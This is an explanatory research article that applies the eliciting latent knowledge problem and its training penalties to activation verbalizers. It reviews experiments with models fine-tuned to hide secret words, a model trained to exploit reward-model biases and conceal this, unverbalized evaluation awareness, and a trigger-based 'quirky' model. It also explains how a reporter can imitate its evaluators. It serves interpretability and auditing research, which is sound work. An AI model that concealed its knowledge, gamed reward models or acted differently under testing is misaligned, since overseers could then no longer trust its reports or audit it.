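# Training penalties from the eliciting latent knowledge problem, applied to activation verbalizers

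## The reporter problem and activation verbalizers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, posed the problem in December 2021. Activation verbalizers, which are more recent, are language models that take in another language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and write text about them. Researchers built them as interpretability tools so that someone auditing a model could ask in plain English what the model represents.

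A verbalizer is also a trained component that answers questions about another model's internal state, which is more or less what ARC was asking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) briefly makes this connection, citing ELK as part of the motivation for reading a model's activations. ARC proposed several training penalties meant to make such a component honest, but found a counterexample to each. Both the penalties and the counterexamples can be applied to verbalizers, although no published experiment seems to have explicitly used ARC's penalties to train one.

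### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators. It uses a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches over action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Sequences that swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, produce predicted footage that looks just as good as the footage from sequences that keep the diamond safe.

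In the tampering cases, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to forecast the footage that follows. In that sense, it "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and rely on cases clear enough that nobody would dispute them.

Their proposed fix is a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers can train it only on cases where they know the answer. The obvious plan is therefore to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is plain on the video, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

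To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows mark which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what sits there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters then fit the training data:

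- The **direct translator** works out the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It runs through the points in space, finds the diamond, and gives the place a human name.
- The **human simulator** extracts only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor's state, then computes what a human would believe after seeing them.

On the easy cases, a human who watches the video gets the right answer, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a clever plan makes the video misleading: the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. The training loss does not steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, toward either reporter. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the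 direct translator.

Better training data solves only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person run the vault, deliberately fool other people, and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. This defeats a reporter that copies the naive onlooker, but not one that does the best possible inference within human concepts, because every trick the operator thought of was a human idea. A superhuman system could still exploit some fact about transistors that is missing from the human understanding of the world. Christiano and colleagues also consider more elaborate schemes, in which AI assistants improve human understanding, and each time they find a bad reporter that the scheme fails to rule out.

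Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that supports the same conclusion in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They recast the problem in causal diagrams that separate what the developers observe from what is hidden from them, and they call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every shift in its environment. They prove that a training strategy which is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluation process, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem rules out a guarantee against this outcome but doesn't show how often it occurs. It covers strategies that depend only on behaviour, so a guarantee would require looking at something other than the answers.

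### Letting a penalty decide

ARC's proposals look at the reporter's insides, or at how it behaves across many predictors and inputs at once. Each adds a *regularizer*, a penalty term that separates solutions which fit the data equally well. In symbols, training minimizes

$$J(r) = L_{QA}(r) + \lambda R(r),$$

where $r$ is a reporter, $L_{QA}$ is its question-answering loss, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the penalty's strength. ARC's pseudocode uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and leaves $R$ blank for each proposal to fill in. One version of $R$ is the sum of the reporter's squared weights, a rough stand-in for complexity. Another is the time the reporter takes to answer.

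Comparing the two reporters gives

$$J(\text{sim}) - J(\text{trans}) = \big[L_{QA}(\text{sim}) - L_{QA}(\text{trans})\big] + \lambda\big[R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})\big].$$

Christiano and colleagues assume at this stage that the labels contain no errors. The first bracket is then zero, so training favors the reporter with the smaller penalty, however small $\lambda$ is. The argument over each proposal is therefore only about the sign of $R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})$.

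Real labels contain errors. Suppose the human simulator copies the labellers' mistakes, making its loss before the penalty $\varepsilon$ lower than the direct translator's. By the same equation, the direct translator now has a lower total loss only if $\lambda[R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})]$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the penalty can be higher for the simulator and still be too weak. But if $\lambda$ is too large, a reporter that barely answers the questions will have a lower total loss than both because its penalty is so small.

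There are also more than two candidate reporters. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, *ELK prize results*, describes an obfuscated human simulator, a reporter that still computes what a human would believe but in a scrambled form. Some contest entries proposed to detect the human simulator by checking whether it is useful for predicting humans. The scrambled version can be useless for this, so the test doesn't show which reporter training has found.

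ARC finds cases like this by playing a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter ought to emerge in that world, and the breaker names a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The builder may then argue that the world is incoherent or demand more detail. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker's world has to be possible but need not be likely. Christiano and colleagues give the reason that a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems overtake people, with little warning and little time to find a replacement.

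The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. ARC therefore sticks to "narrow" questions and leaves borderline cases aside. Narrow questions are straightforward ones about the outside world, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

### How a verbalizer takes in activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, a running vector at every token position. An *activation* here means the value of that vector at one layer and one position. The *target model* is the model whose activations are under study.

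A verbalizer's prompt contains ordinary text plus one or more placeholder tokens. The software replaces the vectors at those placeholders with activations from the target model. The verbalizer then generates text as any language model does, drawing on the placeholder positions as it would on earlier words. It never receives the target model's input text.

The details differ between systems. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, take activations from the target's layer 15 and write them in at layer 0 of the verbalizer, in place of what was there. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, swap a rescaled activation for the embedding of one special token. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation instead of replacing anything, because they saw direct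 replacement make activation sizes grow out of hand in training. After the verbalizer's second layer, they change the vector $h_i$ at placeholder $i$ to

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the target's activation. The added vector always has the same length as the vector already there. The verbalizer therefore gets the direction of the target's activation and loses its length, so anything the target model encodes purely in length is out of reach. (The autoencoders lose it as well, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before use.)

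*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes trained verbalizers from training-free methods, which patch an activation into an unmodified model and prompt the model to describe it. Pan and colleagues call the training-free methods brittle, because middle-layer activations are very different from the embeddings a model normally receives. ARC's penalties apply during training, so they are relevant only to trained verbalizers. There are two main ways to train them.

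#### Training on labelled questions

Pan and colleagues introduced the first such training method. They give the target model a *control*, an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and a *stimulus*, such as a question about the colour of the sky, and record its activations. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about how the assistant will behave. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and learns to answer these questions from the activations, for example by answering "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". Its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, serves as $L_{QA}$. The dataset has 16,732 examples, built from goals, personas and passages of information.

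They found early on that a verbalizer given activations from the whole prompt could take a shortcut and read the words of the instruction (the control) directly from the residual stream. So in part of the data, they withheld the control's activations and supplied only those of the stimulus. The stimulus tokens come after the control, and the target model has already mixed information from the control into them. Some trace of the control therefore remains, but the verbalizer can no longer read its words directly.

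Karvonen and colleagues scaled this up to about a million examples and called the results *activation oracles*. They kept Pan's data and added two more sources. One turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, which needs no labels, the oracle gets activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and must predict up to 20 of the tokens before or after it. During training, the activations come from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way up the target model. Only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) changes, which keeps training to about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

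#### Training on reconstruction

The other route uses no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a verbalizer together with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text, calling the pair a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. Before reconstruction training, the verbalizer learns to output another model's summaries of the text the target model had been reading. NLA training also includes a penalty of the general form above, but its purpose is to keep the verbalizer's text readable, not to choose between an honest reporter and a dishonest one.

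### Matching the two settings

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text, much as the vault's predictor learns by predicting video. The other parts of the two setups correspond as follows.

| ARC's vault | Activation verbalizers |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Target model |
| Predictor's internal state | Activations at chosen layers and positions |
| Video and action sequence | The target model's input text |
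| Reporter | Verbalizer |
| Human answers on easy cases | Answers worked out from a context the researchers know |
| Direct translator | A verbalizer that reports what the target model represents |
| Human simulator | A verbalizer that recovers the input text, then answers by reading it |
| Tampering that no human could spot | Facts the target model holds that its input text does not reveal |

The main worry is the verbalizer's version of the human simulator, which Karvonen and colleagues call *text inversion*. The verbalizer reconstructs what the target model read, then answers by ordinary reading comprehension. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The target model reads a sentence about someone called Alice, and the question is which country she comes from. One verbalizer finds the country that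 the target model associates with Alice. Another recovers the name "Alice" from the activations and answers from its own knowledge of her. If the second verbalizer and the target model know the same things, nobody can tell the two verbalizers apart by their answers.

Li and colleagues use the term *privileged information* for what a model's internal state reveals and its visible behaviour does not. Only the verbalizer that reads the target's own association conveys any. They also built the text inverter as a control, in which one model is trained to rebuild the input from activations and another answers the question from the rebuilt text alone. This control is a working version, for verbalizers, of the human simulator that ARC described as a thought experiment. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained verbalizers behave like it.

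Activation verbalizers also face the gap between easy and hard cases. Training questions have answers that follow from a known text, so text inversion and faithful reading mostly give the same answers. Auditors want to use the verbalizer on questions without such answers. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then ask an oracle for the word. The word is in the target's weights and nowhere in the prompt, so recovering the prompt is not enough.

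This test also gives verbalizer researchers an advantage that ARC's developers lacked, because researchers who plant a fact in a model know the right answer even when the text does not contain it. Karvonen and colleagues use planted facts only for testing, but researchers could also train on them. This would be the same approach as having ARC's human operator fool the camera and then label the footage. It probably has the same weakness, since the labels cover only the kinds of hidden fact that people know how to plant.

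### Where the match is loose

ARC's labels are human judgments, while a verbalizer's labels come from a model that saw the control prompt, from existing datasets, or from the text itself. Few of the verbalizer's labels record what the target model represents. For example, one of the oracle training questions is "Is this statement true?", and its label comes from the dataset. If the target model believes a false statement, a verbalizer that faithfully reports this belief is marked wrong. Pan's data can also have labels that don't match the target model. Target models do not always follow the control instruction, so Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the sample replies too. An answer can therefore describe a pirate when the target model would have kept speaking normally. In both cases, a verbalizer that reads the text well scores higher than one that accurately reports what the model represents.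 This advantage is the $\varepsilon$ from before, and for verbalizers it is hard to assume that it is negligible. Nobody seems to have measured it.

**How much the verbalizer receives.** ARC's reporter receives the predictor's whole internal state, whereas an NLA describes a single activation and an activation oracle usually gets a handful from one layer. Some oracles receive more. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses one that receives the target's residual stream at every layer and position, though still not the text. Receiving fewer activations makes text inversion harder, since one vector may not determine a long prompt. It can also make direct translation impossible if the fact in question is represented at another layer or token.

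ARC deliberately keeps to questions about the outside world and avoids claims about what an AI is trying to do, but auditors often want those claims. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asks an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" An answer to this is much harder to prove unambiguously wrong than an answer about the outside world. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth for such beliefs, so they check whether the verbalizer's output shifts when they make a test look more realistic. The bad reporter here would guess what a reader of the transcript would conclude about the model, and this guess would often be right when the transcript looks like a test.

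Another kind of verbalizer fits neither of ARC's two reporters. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the activation oracle researchers work, warns in its summary of the method that oracles might be too expressive. In its example, a target model represents several clues about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle could read the clues, draw that conclusion itself, and wrongly attribute the belief to the target model. This oracle isn't a text inverter, because it reads real internal information, so a penalty that defeats text inversion may not prevent this error.

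### Two standards for a counterexample

Applying each of ARC's counterexamples to verbalizers raises two separate questions. The first is whether the counterexample still holds in the worst case. By ARC's rules, showing this takes only a coherent description of a target model, a training set and a bad verbalizer that answers the training questions as well as an honest one and incurs no greater penalty. ARC's three conditions still apply, and because the verbalizer has a limited view of the target model, the activations it receives must also contain the fact it gets wrong. Otherwise it fails because it lacks the information, which no penalty could fix.

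The other question is whether the counterexample is likely to be a problem for current language models. This depends on measurable quantities, such as the target model's size, the computation needed to recover a prompt from activations, and how often current verbalizers give answers that the prompt alone could not support. ARC's breaker can assume a predictor as large and strange as the counterexample requires, but an actual target model has a known number of layers and parameters, and the verbalizer is often a copy of it.

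The two answers can easily differ. An oracle that names a secret word missing from its prompt is evidence about that oracle and that target model, but it does not affect a worst-case argument. A worst-case argument, in turn, gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues did not think any of their penalties would succeed in every case, but still valued them for narrowing the set of situations in which training favors the bad reporter.

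## Tests of whether verbalizers read the model or guess from its input

ARC's penalties are worth applying to verbalizers only if verbalizers fail in the way the penalties are meant to prevent, and at least sometimes they do. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers' answers often reflected the input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the target model's. But later activation oracles have recovered secrets that neither the text nor the oracle's own weights contained, so verbalizers can do more than reconstruct the input text.

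### Benchmarks that text alone can solve

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier verbalizer papers had used. Each item is a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, currency, dollar". The target model reads a snippet about the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object from the target's activations. They tested Patchscopes, a training-free method that uses a single activation, and the trained verbalizer from Pan and colleagues. For comparison, they gave the same language model the snippet and the question as text, without any activations.

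Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right from the text alone, averaged over six types of fact. Pan's verbalizer also got 64%, and Patchscopes got 38%, even though it got credit if its output for any layer contained the answer. With Ministral 8B, the text-only score was 68%, compared with 61% for Pan's verbalizer and 27% for Patchscopes. If the verbalizers had been drawing on extra knowledge in the activations, they should have beaten a model given only the text.

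A tie like this shows that the benchmark can't distinguish a direct translator from a text inverter, but it doesn't show which one Pan's verbalizer is. Li and colleagues therefore used their text inverter to check whether inversion was feasible. With layer-15 activations from every token, its reconstructions of the benchmark snippets scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. An unmodified Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text.

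| Fact to name | Original text | Rebuilt text | Pan's verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Food's country | 58% | 59% | 45% |
| Athlete's position | 59% | 58% | 66% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| Product's company | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Star's constellation | 43% | 42% | 41% |

Converting the text to activations and back loses almost nothing. Pan's verbalizer does significantly better than a model given the original text on the two athlete questions, which might mean that it reads something extra in the activations. It might also just answer more briefly, which would help because Li and colleagues only counted answers that appeared in the first 20 tokens.

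Inversion works much worse from a single activation. The best inverter scored only 13 out of 100. It turned a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005, keeping the gist but getting the name wrong. A verbalizer that gets one activation at a time, as an NLA does, would be a fairly poor text inverter.

### Facts that only the target model knows

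To separate information stored in the target model from information stored in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and five favorites, such as a food and a sport. They fine-tuned the target on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. At test time, the target read only "My name is" followed by the name, and the verbalizer had to give the person's attributes. A text inverter can recover the name but not the attributes, because the input doesn't contain them.

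This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people. The third uses made-up names and attributes, such as a sport called Zephyrball.

On the original version, Pan's verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as a model that saw only the text. When the attributes were shuffled, its score dropped to 3%. On the made-up version, both verbalizers scored zero on every attribute, although the target model could recall most of the facts when prompted directly. Li and colleagues also found that the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the shuffled attributes the target had learned. The verbalizer was apparently recovering the name and then guessing what someone with that name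 would be like.

They then did the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up facts and applying it to an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should score zero, because the target model doesn't contain the facts. Pan's verbalizer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guesses don't come from the target model either.

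A companion experiment used a target model that had learned the facts. Pan's verbalizer averaged 24% over the six attributes with this target and 27% with the one that had not learned them. The comparison is rough because the companion experiment used held-out people, but there is no sign that the verbalizer did better when the target had learned the facts.

The activations may have contained little information about these facts, though. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, with no world knowledge of its own) scored only 18% to 38% on the same facts. The models were also small, and Pan's verbalizer was trained on one narrow dataset. So these experiments show that a verbalizer can appear to read activations while answering from its own knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that better-trained verbalizers would do the same.

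### Secrets the oracle never learned

Karvonen and colleagues reran the shuffled test with activation oracles, using their own version of the dataset. Accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, although oracles with less varied training did about as well. These scores are low, but the fine-tuned target models' own grasp of the facts was also uneven. They got over 80% on open-ended questions about the people but only about 55% on yes-or-no versions, where guessing gets 50%.

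Their better evidence comes from models trained to keep secrets. The secret-word test, Taboo, uses 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hide a word. Other copies of Gemma behave as if the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it. A larger Llama model follows but won't reveal hidden instructions, which arrive in its prompt in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits.

On Taboo, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the earlier interpretability methods. On the hidden instructions, it scored 59% compared with 52%. On two of the three tasks, it also beat the best methods that only prompt the target model. On the third, it did worse than starting a sentence such as "The secret is..." for the model to finish.

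Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, before anyone had fine-tuned a secret into it. The oracle therefore can't get the secret word in the Taboo test from its own weights, the way Li's over-informed verbalizer got its answers. The word isn't in the prompt either. A typical prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"

It is possible to work out how well a text inverter could do here. Suppose an oracle recovers the prompt perfectly and uses nothing else. The prompts are the same for all 20 models, so it names word $w$ with the same probability $q(w)$ whichever model it is looking at. If the 20 secret words $w_1, \dots, w_{20}$ are all different and the oracle names one word per answer, its average accuracy is

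$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} q(w_i) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%,$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. It doesn't matter how clever the oracle is or how much it knows about word games. The actual oracle scored 21%. Suppose each of its answers is either a correct reading of the activations or a guess that ignores them. If $f$ is the share of correct readings, then $0.21 \le f + 0.05(1-f)$, so $f$ is at least 0.17. At least one answer in six has to come from something specific to that target model.

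The highest accuracy a verbalizer can expect from guessing depends on the number of possible secrets. With two genders it is 50%, so a gender score has to be much higher to be evidence that the verbalizer reads the model. An oracle trained only on Pan's data reached 91% on the gender task, but only 65% at the next-best learning rate.

The calculation doesn't apply to the hidden instructions. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but the prompt contains the instruction, encoded in base64. An oracle that rebuilt the string could in principle decode it, as the target model does.

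Even on Taboo, a score above 5% doesn't prove direct translation. The oracle might have inferred the word from clues in the activations, as in Anthropic's example of the Irish user.

In another experiment, they ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. The subtraction should cancel much of what the two runs share, including the prompt. When the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the oracle could tell that one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. An auditing agent using the oracle's outputs averaged 2 out of 5, which means finding the general topic of the fine-tuning. It averaged the same with an existing method designed for such differences. Most of the fine-tuned models showed almost no wider misalignment, so a higher score may not have been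 possible.

### The auditing result and its confound

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a more elaborate secret. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during its training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

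An AI agent then investigated the target, and succeeded if it showed the target had learned that its habits were documented reward-model biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed set of learned features, did not reliably help.

The NLA's training text contained none of the Oxford documents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized it from the audited model, so its weights already held the secret. They acknowledge this. Suppose an activation represents only chocolate in a recipe. An uninformed verbalizer would write about chocolate, but the NLA could recognize chocolate as an item on the Oxford list and mention "known reward model biases", even if the target model wasn't representing those biases at that moment. Li's over-informed verbalizer had the same advantage. The sparse autoencoders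 didn't, so comparing them with the NLA isn't quite fair.

Inherited knowledge alone doesn't easily explain some of the results. The NLA that named the reward-model biases read a layer just before the target's midpoint. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned individual biases but not the reward-model concept behind them. Earlier work with a different method also found reward-model features near the midpoint but not at later layers. If the NLA were only repeating inherited knowledge, the choice of layer shouldn't matter so much. Still, activations from some layers might be more likely than others to trigger that repetition.

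The obvious control is to initialize the NLA from the original Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the altered one. This seems feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs appear to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully.

An auditor may not care whether the NLA's information came from the activation or the NLA's weights. If the NLA reveals that someone trained the model on the Oxford paper, the audit has succeeded either way. But the source matters a great deal for determining what the target was representing when it wrote the recipe.

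### Evaluation awareness

The NLA experiments on evaluation awareness have a different weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed any suspicion. Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts used as a control, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

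A text inverter would make exactly this mistake, and it would also do well on the main comparison. One NLA description called a chemistry problem "GPQA-style", after a well-known science benchmark, and many human readers could have said the same. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several changes were within noise. But rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as the model's beliefs, so we would expect this result from either reporter.

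Their steering experiment better distinguishes reading the model from guessing from its input. They subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a matched prompt saying it was being tested. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. The evaluation prompts stayed the same, so a verbalizer that only recovered the prompt should have given the same answer each time.

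Two gaps remain. Steering also changes what the model writes, and the NLA was reading tokens from the response, so it could have inferred the steering from the text. It is also easier to show that the NLA detects a test-related vector researchers have added than to show that it detects a belief the model formed by itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that an NLA is less prone to drawing its own conclusions because it sees only one activation, while a model asked about the whole transcript can piece together clues it had missed before. They observe partial inversion, with some NLA descriptions quoting sentences from the input word for word. An NLA description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't reproduce a longer input in full, but one telling sentence would often be enough to answer a question. In separate tests, NLA descriptions become more informative over training,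 but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. The tests are useful for comparing one NLA with another, but they don't rule out text inversion.

### What users report, and AObench

People who used activation oracles on new problems complained that the answers were often vague or made up, and that good answers were hard to tell from text inversion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded in *Building Better Activation Oracles* by changing the training recipe and releasing AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes Taboo, detecting sycophancy and predicting when a model will revise its reasoning. Their changes raised the average chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435.

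They blame part of the problem on Pan's training questions, which are about details of a complicated prompt. If a detail isn't easy to find in the activations, the verbalizer can lower its loss only by reconstructing the prompt or guessing, so training may teach it to do both.

Their replacement dataset starts from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Another language model splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. Using this dataset raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The new dataset improves $L_{QA}$ without adding a penalty.

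Progress on vagueness and hallucination was more mixed. The score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new dataset initially made hallucination worse, probably because a judge can find more faults in a specific answer. Later changes brought the score for avoiding hallucination to about 85%, but Bauer and colleagues still say that oracles hallucinate frequently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in their own oracles. When they asked one why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

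Sampling several answers and keeping only the cases where they agree improves accuracy. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filters out unstable guesses, but it wouldn't catch a text inverter that gives the same wrong answer every time.

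Some of the early complaints about oracles came from how people scored the answers. Users had reported that oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to almost anything. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but it leaned more strongly towards "Yes" for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. So the oracle did have relevant information, though this result doesn't show whether that information came from the model's state or from the wording of the model's reasoning.

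### What each test can and cannot show

The easiest check is a text-only control, which gives a language model the same text and question without the activations. If the control does as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark provides no evidence that the verbalizer reads anything beyond the text. A verbalizer that beats the control may just have had better training for the task. For example, Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The higher score beat that of a copy of the target model that could read the full text, but the copy had not been trained to answer such questions.

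A fairer control would be a model trained on the same questions as the oracle, with text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found that the control and the oracle performed similarly, but they aren't confident enough in the result to offer it as strong evidence.

Even a reliable tie with the text-only control would be hard to interpret. The control starts as a copy of the target model, so it computes much the same activations from the same text and may be able to use them directly. The control is therefore most useful when the target has learned something the control hasn't.

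A second option is to build the verbalizer from a different model. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, and it scored between 0% and 20% on the fact benchmark, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama verbalizer. Success on facts that only Llama knew would have been persuasive evidence that the verbalizer read the activations, but the low scores are much less informative because, as Li and colleagues say, inadequate training might explain them.

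Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using an earlier version of the target, whose activations are similar. However, the test covers only what fine-tuning added. If the target learned something in pretraining, the oracle probably has that knowledge too, and this would include much of what an auditor might ask about.

Researchers can also keep the visible tokens fixed and swap the activations. AObench has a test in which the same tokens follow different earlier contexts, and the oracle's answers should differ. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and the right answer is "yes" for one member of each pair and "no" for the other. A verbalizer that relies only on the visible tokens gives both members the same answer, so it gets exactly 100 of the 200 questions right. A higher score shows that it uses something else in the activations. This could still be the earlier text, which leaves traces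 in the activations that a good enough inverter would recover. To rule this out, researchers have to keep the whole input the same and change the model, as with the 20 Taboo models.

Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles for passing a swap test, which is the closest anyone seems to have come to training directly against text inversion. They used reinforcement learning with a language model judge that also rewarded answers for being specific, adding insight, following instructions and not being obviously wrong. The resulting oracles improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the judge did not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. Because the reward combined five criteria, it's impossible to tell what the swap test contributed.

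The remaining approach is to train a target model to give answers that contradict information encoded in its activations. In 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues built "quirky" language models for research on ELK. These models answered questions correctly unless the prompt contained the name "Bob", which triggered systematic errors. Linear probes on the activations could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

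This worked well for probes because a probe, unlike a verbalizer, can't do arithmetic or recall facts for itself. If a quirky model gives the wrong answer to a sum, a verbalizer might recover the sum from the activations, solve it and report the right answer without using the target's knowledge of it. Tests of verbalizers therefore need hidden knowledge that the verbalizer couldn't work out alone. The Taboo models meet this condition. So does the reward-model audit, provided that the NLA doesn't start from the audited model.

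However, planted secrets may be unusually easy to read, because narrow fine-tuning can leave strong traces throughout a model's activations. The Taboo and gender models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect. Karvonen and colleagues still caution that real training changes a model in many more ways than planting a single behavior does.

Li and colleagues suggest a test that wouldn't need planted secrets. Researchers would collect questions that the target and the verbalizer's underlying model already answer differently, perhaps because their training data ends at different dates. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Questions that the target gets wrong and the verbalizer's underlying model gets right would be the most informative, because a verbalizer that answers from its own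 knowledge would give the correct answer and fail the test.

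## Penalizing the verbalizer's complexity

ARC's first proposal is to penalize complexity, on the grounds that an honest reporter has less to store. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the world. The direct translator needs only a definition for each human concept, such as which of the predictor's variables make up a diamond. It can leave out how the concepts bear on one another, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening. Translation should therefore be the simpler program. ARC's pseudocode uses the penalty

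$$R(r) = \lVert \theta_r \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_r$ is the list of the reporter's weights. The exact measure matters little to ARC. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would do, and so would early stopping, which ends training before the network has had time to fit anything elaborate. ARC expects one counterexample to defeat them all.

A stronger version trains a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one precise question. A translator that only has to locate diamonds needs very few definitions. A human simulator still needs most of the human model to answer even one question well, because what people believe about the diamond depends on what they believe about cameras, doors and burglars.

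### How the translator outgrows the simulator

The counterexample is a bigger predictor. The simulator's size depends on the human's model, which stays the same, but the translator has to connect human concepts to however the predictor represents the world, so it can keep growing. ARC gives the example of asking how many people are in a room. The definition of a person is fairly short if the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, longer if it uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. ARC concedes that this example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of levels, but other mismatches could have the same effect. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, even for a single question.

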